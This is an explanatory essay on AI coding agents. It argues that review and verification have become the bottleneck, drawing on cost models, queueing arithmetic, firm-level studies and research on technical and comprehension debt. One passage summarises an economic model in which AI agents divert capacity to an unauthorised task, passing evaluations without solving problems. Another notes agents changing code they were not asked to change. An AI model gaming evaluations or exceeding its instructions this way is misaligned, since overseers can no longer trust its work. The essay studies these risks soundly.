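The cost formula doesn't account for how many changes arrive. It gives a 60-line fix and a 600-line fix the same verification cost if their errors take equally long to surface, and the hundredth change of the day costs no more than the first. The paper discusses experts who run out of hours and have to check samples, but its two cost curves don't include this limit. Other models include it directly. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) assumes a fixed supply of reviewers' time, with each further hour on the same piece of work adding less than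 the one before. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and scientific discovery, shows that when verifying costs far more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much a system can verify.

Checking can also be partial. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how deeply to check an AI system's output. Shallow checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones may mean redoing a calculation or consulting a specialist. In one version of the model, checking to depth *s*, between 0 and 1, costs *s* + *s*²/2, so the first half costs 0.625 and the second half costs 0.875. A firm that can't afford to verify a payment system fully can still check it halfway, so the three tasks in the risk zone need not go entirely unchecked.

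### If wages and prices respond

Changes in wages may limit how much agents misbehave, an effect that is missed if wages are taken as given. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, lets wages adjust in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. If agents divert a lot of capacity, firms have less use for human workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that gives some weight to profit has a reason to divert less.

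A second effect works against this brake. In Pinter's model, diverting capacity raises the risk of a loss to all firms, such as one caused by a large cyberattack. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to them as the risk grows. The economy can then settle into either little diversion and high incomes or a lot of diversion and low incomes.

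Pinter also finds that spending more on verification doesn't always make people better off. If every firm checks more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can do better, because it cuts diversion and risk without reducing useful production. So the amount of checking relative to the number of agents may matter, as well as the total amount.

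The brake works only if agents value profit. That is a strong assumption, since offering language models money made no detectable difference in experiments by Belotti and colleagues. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about revenue because it pays for the agent's computing budget. His numbers are also tentative, because he got them by asking AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single state with fairly little diversion.

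### Could checking get cheaper too?

Catalini and colleagues agree that it could, and prove that in their model any tool that shortens the feedback delay makes more tasks checkable. Suppose better monitoring lets people check two of the original three risky tasks. People can then check seven tasks, agents can do seven, and six are in both groups. The measurability gap falls to zero, and only one task remains in the risk zone.

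In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interviewer asked Catalini whether more technology would just create more to verify. He accepted that it could introduce new risks, but said the right tools would reduce the burden by condensing an agent's behaviour into signals a person can audit, as a cockpit does for a pilot. He said this would turn an infinite, biological problem into a finite, economic and technological one. This is more hopeful than the MIT Sloan press release, which describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology".

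In the model, firms can also have AI systems do the checking, and doing so costs less as compute grows. But the authors argue that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, so that more work appears verified while alignment gets worse. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is large but don't measure.

Checking can be expensive even when no person is involved. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating false news articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. Part of that difference comes from pricing the checker at a more expensive model's rates and adding 2.5 cents for every web search. The comparison also doesn't show how these costs change over time, which is what the argument about scarcity concerns. A check that costs 200 times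 as much as the work may still be affordable, since a newspaper could easily spend 20 cents on checking an article before repeating its claims.

How hard a mathematical proof is to check depends on how it is written. Catalini and colleagues list proofs as easy to verify, because people can confirm a proof without knowing how an AI system found it. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls verification "the expensive step", since AI can now produce papers much faster than referees can read them. These views are compatible because a computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, whereas a referee has to work through an ordinary paper line by line.

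Whoever produces the work can make it easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A little extra effort by the author saves each of those readers time. A coding agent could return a 60-line fix for a double-charging bug with a test that reproduces it, instead of 600 lines and a short summary. If agents' time costs less than reviewers' time, it makes sense to have agents spend more of it making their work easy to check.

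Better tools will make some kinds of work easier to check than others. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper about how firms buy AI services, distinguishes work that is hard to check because nobody has invested in evaluation tools from work that needs expert judgement or knowledge of the context. The first kind should get easier to check as tools improve. With the second, a customer may be unable to tell whether the work is correct even after using it. Checking the payment fix involves both difficulties. A test can establish whether the old double charges would happen again, but somebody has to know that wholesale customers place the same order twice.

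Catalini told Farsight that software is special because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and that other kinds of knowledge work will follow. Under the cost formula, code should be among the cheapest work to verify because feedback on it comes quickly. If reviewers are falling behind even on code, the most likely cause is the amount of it, which the formula leaves out.

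## What happens to code review when agents write most of the code?

A higher volume of changes lengthens the wait for review. Suppose the online shop has grown, and its reviewers can together handle 120 changes in a 40-hour week. Developers submit 100 a week, so the reviewers have about a sixth of their time to spare. Then the developers adopt coding agents and submit 115. The reviewers can still keep up, but the average change now takes four times as long to get through the queue.

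This result comes from the simplest standard model of a queue. Changes arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and the reviewers work through a single line, one change at a time. Counting both the wait and the review itself, the average time in weeks is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Changes submitted per week | Average time per change | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
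| 100 | 2 working hours | 5 |
| 115 | 8 working hours | 23 |
| 116 | 10 working hours | 29 |
| 120 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The time rises so steeply because reviewers can't use spare time on a quiet Monday to review changes that arrive on a busy Thursday. With 100 changes a week, they have enough spare time to clear the backlog after a busy day. With 115, they have spare time only 4% of the week, and one backlog often runs into the next. With 130, they fall ten changes further behind every week, and after three months the backlog is more than a week's work.

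When the number of changes rises from 115 to 116, whoever submits the extra change waits ten hours for it, and everyone else's changes take two hours longer. The submitter has no reason to consider the delay to others, and producing the extra change takes little effort with an agent.

If agents write longer changes and each review takes 10% more time, capacity drops from 120 changes a week to 109. The original 100 changes then take an average of 4.4 hours each instead of two, and 115 would exceed capacity. Reviewers also specialise, which increases delays. Suppose the codebase has ten parts, each with its own reviewers who can handle 12 changes a week and receive 11.5. The totals are still 115 changes and a capacity of 120, but a change now takes two weeks on average.

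In practice, people act to stop a review queue from growing forever. The shop could move developers from writing to reviewing, have reviewers read less carefully, or let some changes through unread. If developers submit 150 changes a week and 32% skip review, only 102 join the queue, and these take just over two hours each. On a chart, the shop's review times would look almost as short as they did before it had agents.

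### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, presumably because more people were submitting code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

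The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not meeting the target just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more and longer changes to read. The company did not cap its budget for AI tools, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% before the surge to 68% by the end of the period, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He et al. call a human review substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment rather than only clicking "approve". The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%.

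These percentages are easier to interpret alongside the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, it ended up with about 310:

| What people did | Before the surge | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, people commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but human review covered a shrinking share of the total. Nine times as many changes went in without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

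A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the reviewer may have found nothing wrong or an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. But careful readers normally have questions about some changes, and there is no sign that the code became clear enough for them to ask half as often.

Review times at the company followed the pattern of the queue example. He and colleagues found that the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished rose through 2025 to about 66 hours and then fell. It fell because the company sent fewer changes through substantive human review. For changes that did receive such a review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

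He and colleagues have better evidence for what caused the extra code than for what changed the reviews. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output with their own earlier output and with their colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. The shift to automated review also happened for everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The data come from one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

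### Slower reviews at several hundred firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use a much broader sample. Their data cover code, calendars and task lists, and come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. The comparison isolates the effect of the tools only if both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because when a firm adopts the tools depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take.

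The paper was revised during 2026, and its two latest versions give different results for coding agents. The November figures here are from the version dated November 14, as reported in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same number of firms.

| | August 4 version | November 14 version |
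|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

Chen and Stratton count a task as finished when a team marks an "issue", such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, as resolved. In August, they could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, but their November estimate is above that limit. The later data include five more months, in which agents improved and firms had longer to adapt, but the set of firms also changed. People who cite the paper as evidence that agents produce more code but no more software are relying on the August version.

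Both versions identify review as the bottleneck. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. Reviewers made 38.6% more comments per change. The August version adds that a larger share of changes needed revision. Firms also moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent writing code fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

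Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so if those percentages are comparable, labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06). This suggests that reviewers were not giving each change much more attention. Most of the 58.5% increase in elapsed time must then have been waiting, perhaps for the author to answer a comment or for the reviewer to return. The comments and revisions are better evidence of stricter review than the elapsed time is.

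Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if reviewers were chosen at random. A firm with fifty reviewers may have only two who understand its payment system. As in the example of the ten specialised queues, those two can be overwhelmed while the other reviewers have time to spare.

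### From code written to software released

A bottleneck should show up as a gap between how much code developers write and how much software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured that gap for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

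The study distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone and return a finished change. Developers who used all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, the saved steps that make up a change, and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they published only 1.3 times as many releases, packaged versions that people can install.

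The working paper dated May 27, 2026 reports that all three generations combined increased commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Agents that work alongside the developer account for a 20% increase in releases by themselves.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. At 0.25, if AI-written code became 10% cheaper relative to human work, a firm would use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work.

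A simplified version of their model has a single stage that combines code with human effort, giving each equal weight:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to about 1.26, which is as high as more code alone can take it. But if the firm doubles the code and adds 20% more human effort, output reaches 1.42.

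The limit tightens when one stage feeds another. Suppose people turn code into approved pull requests, then turn those into releases. If both stages follow the same formula, unlimited code yields 26% more approved pull requests, which yield only 10% more releases. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why the gains shrink with each step between writing code and releasing it.

Code review is only part of that human effort. People also decide what to build, test the whole product and prepare the launch, and Demirer and colleagues don't measure each task separately. Counting releases also misses some improvements. A team that releases monthly will still publish twelve versions a year if each contains twice as many features. The paper's data cover mostly public projects, whereas much of the software that firms write is for internal use. The 0.25 is therefore best read as a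 summary of how quickly the gains fade, not as a measurement of reviewers.

They also studied four app and software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and faster code review would solve neither problem.

Chen and Stratton's November version contains a projection with the same logic. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Such long projections depend heavily on the model behind them. Woodruff worries about what managers will do with the second number. Smaller changes and better tests would shorten the time to approval, but so would approving more changes automatically.

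### Did review become thinner or stricter?

Woodruff argued that teams receiving large amounts of AI-written code mostly approve it with little scrutiny. He withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's paper, because the typical firm in it seemed to be reviewing code more closely. Woodruff's original claim looks about right for the company that He and colleagues studied.

Both studies found that AI-written code moved slowly once a person started to review it, though they disagree about how many changes got that far. He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, and people made about 9% more comments on them.

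The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Chen and Stratton report average times and average numbers of comments, while He and colleagues report the share of changes that people reviewed. Those averages can rise even as the share falls. Comments per pull request rose by about 40% at He's company after the June 2025 target, close to Chen and Stratton's 38.6%, although some of the comments may have come from automated reviewers. Someone who saw only that increase would have concluded that review there had become stricter.

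The samples differ too. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably better organised than most. An average over 655 firms can also mask a minority that have largely given up on human review, so Chen and Stratton's results are consistent with there being a hundred companies like He's.

Company policy probably matters more than carelessness by tired reviewers. The company studied by He and colleagues had a target that counted merged pull requests but ignored the quality of review. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people will neglect review under such a target. Towards the end of the study, management also began sending some changes through AI review followed by automatic approval. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go in without human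 review.

But the biggest difference may be volume. Pull requests rose by about 36% in Chen and Stratton's November estimate, and by 210% at He's company. A firm can absorb an extra third by moving people into review and accepting longer waits, but it can't absorb a tripling that way unless it moves most of its developers. What happened at He's company fits this explanation. Reviews there slowed during 2025, and overall times came down only as more changes bypassed human reviewers. Slow, strict review and thin review may therefore be two stages of the same process, with Chen and Stratton's average firm still in the first.

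One company's history isn't enough to show whether volume or policy is the main reason changes are merged without human review. Chen and Stratton's data could be used for a better test, which would compare the share of unreviewed merges at firms where volume rose a little and firms where it rose a lot. Volume is the main cause if the share climbs only at firms where volume rose a lot, while policy is the main cause if the share varies just as much among firms with similar growth.

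He's company does not seem to be a rare exception. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of them, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 14% had clear review standards for AI-generated code that they applied consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding a shortage of human reviewers. Its chief executive told Kerner that product managers used to have to choose which ideas were worth coding because engineers' time was expensive, but that agents can now turn almost any idea into code, so the choice has moved to review.

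More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, according to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. Whether an automated review can replace a human one depends on which faults it catches, and usage figures don't measure that.

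### What flat revert and bug counts can show

If thinner review let in many more bad changes, teams should have had to revert, or undo, more of them. At He's company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. If each developer was also submitting about 36% more pull requests, there were roughly a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request.

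This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The evidence from He's company covers about ten months in which people reviewed a much smaller share of the code. Perhaps many of the dropped reviews had never caught much. A firm can be right to drop a check, as with the second reviewer in the payment example, who cost more than he saved. The company may also have picked its safest changes to go in without review.

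Bug counts stayed flat at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Woodruff thinks this is because agents submit worse code but reviewers catch the faults before customers see them, which would also explain the extra comments and revisions. But the counts would also have stayed flat if the code was no worse than before and most of the delay was waiting. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many of the extra comments led to a real fault being fixed.

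The number of reverts can grow even when their share of all changes stays the same. If 2% of changes are reverts and a company goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000, reverts rise from 20 to 60. Customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the percentage. At He's company, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times.

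Developers often repair a faulty change with another change, which doesn't count as a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than any other kind, to about 2.6 times their earlier level. These may have fixed old faults that nobody had had time for, or new faults that agents had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix, rather than a new feature, than they were after other changes. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. They also classified pull requests by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which could have skewed the counts.

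Other faults don't appear in any of these counts. If the payment fix blocks wholesale customers' repeat orders, the shop may see only slightly lower sales. Nobody will revert the change or report a bug until a customer complains and somebody traces the complaint to those 600 lines. Neither study measured outages, security breaches, or whether the code had become harder to change.

An increase in rare, serious failures is the hardest to detect. Suppose one merged change in 2,000 causes a serious failure, and a company merges 1,000 changes a month. It can expect six such failures a year. If thinner review doubles the risk, it can expect twelve. But even if the risk hadn't changed, 18 failures over two years would split 6 and 12, or more unevenly, about 24% of the time. So after a year of twice as many serious failures, the manager still couldn't be confident that the risk had changed.

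## What builds up in a codebase when code is merged without being understood?

Suppose the manager merges the 600-line payment fix without reading it, and the double charges stop. The merge may still have left the shop with four different hidden problems.

The new code may contain a defect, such as refusing wholesale customers' repeat orders. It may also carry technical debt, which is extra future work caused by quick or poor choices in the code. For example, if the agent copied its duplicate check into three files, developers must make every later change to the rule three times. The shop may also have comprehension debt, the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to change it safely. Perhaps nobody can explain how the system now decides that two charges are duplicates. Finally, the reasons for the agent's choices may be lost. Suppose it treats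 charges less than 60 seconds apart as duplicates because the card processor can retry a payment for up to 50 seconds. If nobody recorded that reason, a developer who later shortens the limit to 30 seconds will bring back some of the double charges.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, "cognitive debt" is a team's loss of shared understanding, and "intent debt" is the loss of recorded reasons and goals, which shows up as missing or outdated documents and tests. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) treats comprehension debt as one form of cognitive debt.

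Each problem needs a different remedy. In a course Storey taught, a student team shipped features quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and tidying the code would not have told them.

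### Measuring what tests can't detect

| What builds up | Ways to measure it | What these can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Failed tests, bug reports, outages | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Technical debt | Scans for known bad patterns, time a new developer needs to make a change | Poor overall design |
| Comprehension debt | Questions about the code, searches for planted faults, changes made without an agent | Knowledge the team will need but the exercise doesn't cover |
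| Lost reasons | Comparison of written goals and decisions with what the code does | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

Technical debt has the most established tools. Static analysis programs such as SonarQube scan code without running it and flag patterns that tend to cause trouble. But *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 academic and practitioner sources and found no standard benchmark for the technical debt that language models add.

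Companies have even less evidence by which to judge comprehension debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collected suggestions from 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One source proposes a quarterly audit in which a team picks AI-written files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Others suggest tracking how long the team takes to recover from failures and what share of changes cause them. The debt affects these two figures only after it has done some harm, and other problems, such as a staff shortage, can also make them worse.

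A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so it can't detect whether anyone understands the code. If the only developer who understands the payment system resigns, every test will still pass. Deleting the document that explains why the code has a 60-second limit won't make a test fail either.

Tests can preserve some of the reasons behind code, though. The next developer can learn a rule from a test named "wholesale customers may repeat an order within a minute", and the test fails if somebody breaks that rule. Storey recommends writing tests that capture a system's purpose in this way. If an agent instead derives its tests from the code it just wrote, the tests will record what the code does, including its mistakes.

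### How many faults get through

Defects are the easiest of the four problems to put numbers on. As an illustration, assume that 4% of changes are faulty and that human review catches 60% of the faults in the changes it covers. The number of faults that escape each week is then

escapes = changes × 0.04 × (1 − share reviewed × 0.6)

If a team makes 100 changes a week and reviews 89% of them, about 1.9 faults go uncaught each week. That rises to about 7.3 when the team makes 310 changes and reviews 68%. He and colleagues observed this growth in volume and fall in review at the company that doubled its output per developer. The results are not estimates for that company, because the 4% fault rate and the 60% of faults caught in review are invented.

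Most of the increase comes from the larger number of changes. If people still reviewed 89% of the 310 changes, 5.8 faults would escape. Each of the last three rows of the table alters one thing about the case where people review 68% of 310 changes.

| Arrangement | Faults that escape per week |
|---|---|
| 100 changes, 89% reviewed | 1.9 |
| 310 changes, 89% reviewed | 5.8 |
| 310 changes, 68% reviewed | 7.3 |
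| Only safer changes, 1% of them faulty, skip review | 4.4 |
| An automated reviewer also checks every change and catches 40% of faults | 4.4 to 5.8 |
| Better tests halve the share of faulty changes | 3.7 |

How much automated review helps depends on whether it finds the same faults as people do. If the faults it catches are unrelated to the ones people catch, it removes 40% of the faults that would have escaped, leaving 4.4. If it catches only faults that a human reviewer would also have caught, it helps only with changes that nobody reviewed, and 5.8 faults escape.

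Better tests help at every volume because they stop faulty changes before anyone has to review them. But the figure of 3.7 may be too low, because tests tend to catch the obvious faults and leave the ones that are harder for reviewers to spot. If reviewers catch only half of those, 4.1 escape.

The number of faults in the code depends on how quickly they are repaired. If an escaped fault stays for ten weeks on average, 1.9 new ones a week mean about 19 in the code, and 7.3 a week mean about 73. To get back to 19, the company would have to cut the average stay to about two and a half weeks. An agent can write a repair quickly, but somebody or something has to notice the fault first. The repair may also introduce a new fault.

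### How long problems stay in real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed about 302,600 commits, or saved changes, from 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Each commit's records named one of five AI coding tools. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and counted a new warning as an issue the AI had introduced if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

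About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it. Examples include unused variables and code that silently ignores every error. Another 6.0% were mistakes that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were possible security weaknesses.

In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the issues the researchers could track were still present. Older issues were about as likely to survive as newer ones, at 22.8% for those introduced more than nine months earlier and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If projects cleaned up steadily, far fewer of the oldest issues should have survived. Projects may instead remove most issues early and leave the rest, although the older and newer commits may also differ in other ways. Some issues disappeared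 only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and more correctness mistakes than they fixed.

Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written commits, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. The study therefore can't show that AI-written code ages worse than other code. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, about 18 per commit, so a few bad commits may account for much of the total.

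The issues also vary greatly in severity. An unused variable may waste a few seconds of the next developer's time. But in Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, an AI agent used a variable it had never defined. Any attempt to run that part of the program would have failed, and the mistake stayed in the code for 42 days.

Developers' accounts are mixed too. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. Some said AI had helped them restructure and test old code, while others described rework after AI misunderstood the project or changed things they hadn't asked it to change. The most common concern in the survey, which 73.0% agreed with, was that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of developers' skills.

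### What developers understand of code an AI wrote for them

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that measured comprehension directly, with results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults, and didn't know beforehand that they would be asked to.

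| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI cut participants' average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to less than 15, and they spent only 30 seconds longer searching the code for faults. But they missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in the code they wrote without AI. One missed fault in a payment system can cost far more than the roughly ten minutes of developer time saved.

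Each participant's two solutions had passed the researchers' tests before the search began, so the test results did not reveal the difference in understanding. Ten participants admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One said that once the tests passed, any trouble was "a problem for my future self".

Memory accounted for part of the gap. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten solutions, but only 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted ones. Developers forget their own code too, so the gap might be smaller a month later. It might also be larger in a big system, where there is more to understand. Each task was to write a single function, and participants used a chat tool with a fairly small model, not a coding agent.

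In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. They compared students whose agent edited their code directly with students whose chatbot gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers conventionally call large.

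The students using the agent could accept or reject each edit and received summaries of what it had done, but this didn't make up for not writing the code themselves. The manager has much the same information when a pull request arrives. Comprehension was lower among students who pasted the task description into the prompt and accepted edits automatically. Students still preferred the agent to the chatbot.

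All the students then had to add features to their own code with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. After adjusting for how well the first version worked, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. This adjustment is questionable because a chatbot user whose first version worked as well as an agent user's was probably a stronger programmer, and a short background quiz may not have captured that. It is safer to conclude that the agent users' better code roughly made up for their weaker understanding of it.

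Comprehension debt can also cause problems long after the merge. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students who spent eight weeks building apps in teams. Some accepted code they didn't understand in one two-week stage, then got stuck when they had to modify it in a later one. Others relied on AI so much that they stopped working through errors themselves, or lacked the knowledge to notice its mistakes. Some had trouble because their chatbot couldn't see the rest of the project, a problem that agents with access to the codebase have partly solved.

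The diaries describe how the debt arises but don't measure how much of it there was. They also describe a way to avoid it. One student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. Ahmad points out that telling students to check AI's work isn't enough, because those who rely on AI most tend to have the least knowledge to check its work. A manager who has never worked on payment code would have similar trouble checking it.

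### Is the code harder for someone else to change?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is worse in itself by checking whether developers who had never seen it found it harder to work on. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other participants, who developed it further without AI.

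The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether the code they received had been written with or without AI. There was a hint that code from habitual AI users led to slightly better results. In the first group, the median time with AI was 30.7% shorter, so the original developers saved time without any detectable harm to the developers who took over their code.

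This is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance necessarily creates technical debt. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and covered one feature in one small application. Small problems could still add up over hundreds of changes. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 GitHub projects in which adopting Cursor, an AI coding tool, sped up development but also substantially increased code complexity.

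The experiment also couldn't detect comprehension debt, because everyone in the second group started with code they had never seen. Its results are therefore compatible with those on planted faults, since AI-assisted code may be no harder for a newcomer to understand while the person who produced it loses part of an author's usual advantage. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found 21.6 percentage points more of the faults in code they had written by hand than in unfamiliar code, and 13.1 points more in code they had produced with AI assistance.

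With handwritten code, at least one person has usually thought through every line. If an agent writes the code and it is merged without anyone reading it, the whole team knows as little about it as a newcomer would.

### Leaving maintenance to agents

Some teams deal with code they don't understand by giving it back to an agent. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, most of whom also use such agents in their own work. One said that when a bug appears in code that nobody understands, the team asks an agent to diagnose and fix it, then runs regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works.

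In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, 53.9% rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices. Lyu and colleagues object that it bypasses comprehension debt without repaying it. That isn't necessarily a reason to avoid it. If agents can keep the payment system working for years, it may not matter that nobody at the shop can explain it.

One interviewee compared coding agents to compilers, whose output programmers once felt they had to check, though most eventually stopped. The comparison is weak because a compiler doesn't have to fill gaps in its instructions, as an agent does. Storey reports a better argument, that managers have always had to trust team members whose work they don't understand in detail. But a manager can ask an employee a year later why they set a limit at 60 seconds, while an agent that made the same choice may have kept no memory of the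 job.

Agents can repay some of the debt by restructuring code and writing missing tests. The commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed slightly more code smells than they added. Agents can also explain code. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues use AI to produce walkthroughs, and one describes an agent that quizzes developers and blocks a change until they can explain it. *Vibe-GUIDE* gives developers a graph of the project that they can inspect and modify while an agent works on the code. Oertel and colleagues report that, in a test with 16 people, it shifted participants' understanding towards how the parts of a project relate.

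An explanation reduces comprehension debt only if somebody understands it. Storey warns that teams may let AI produce documentation without building their own understanding, which makes the debt harder to notice.

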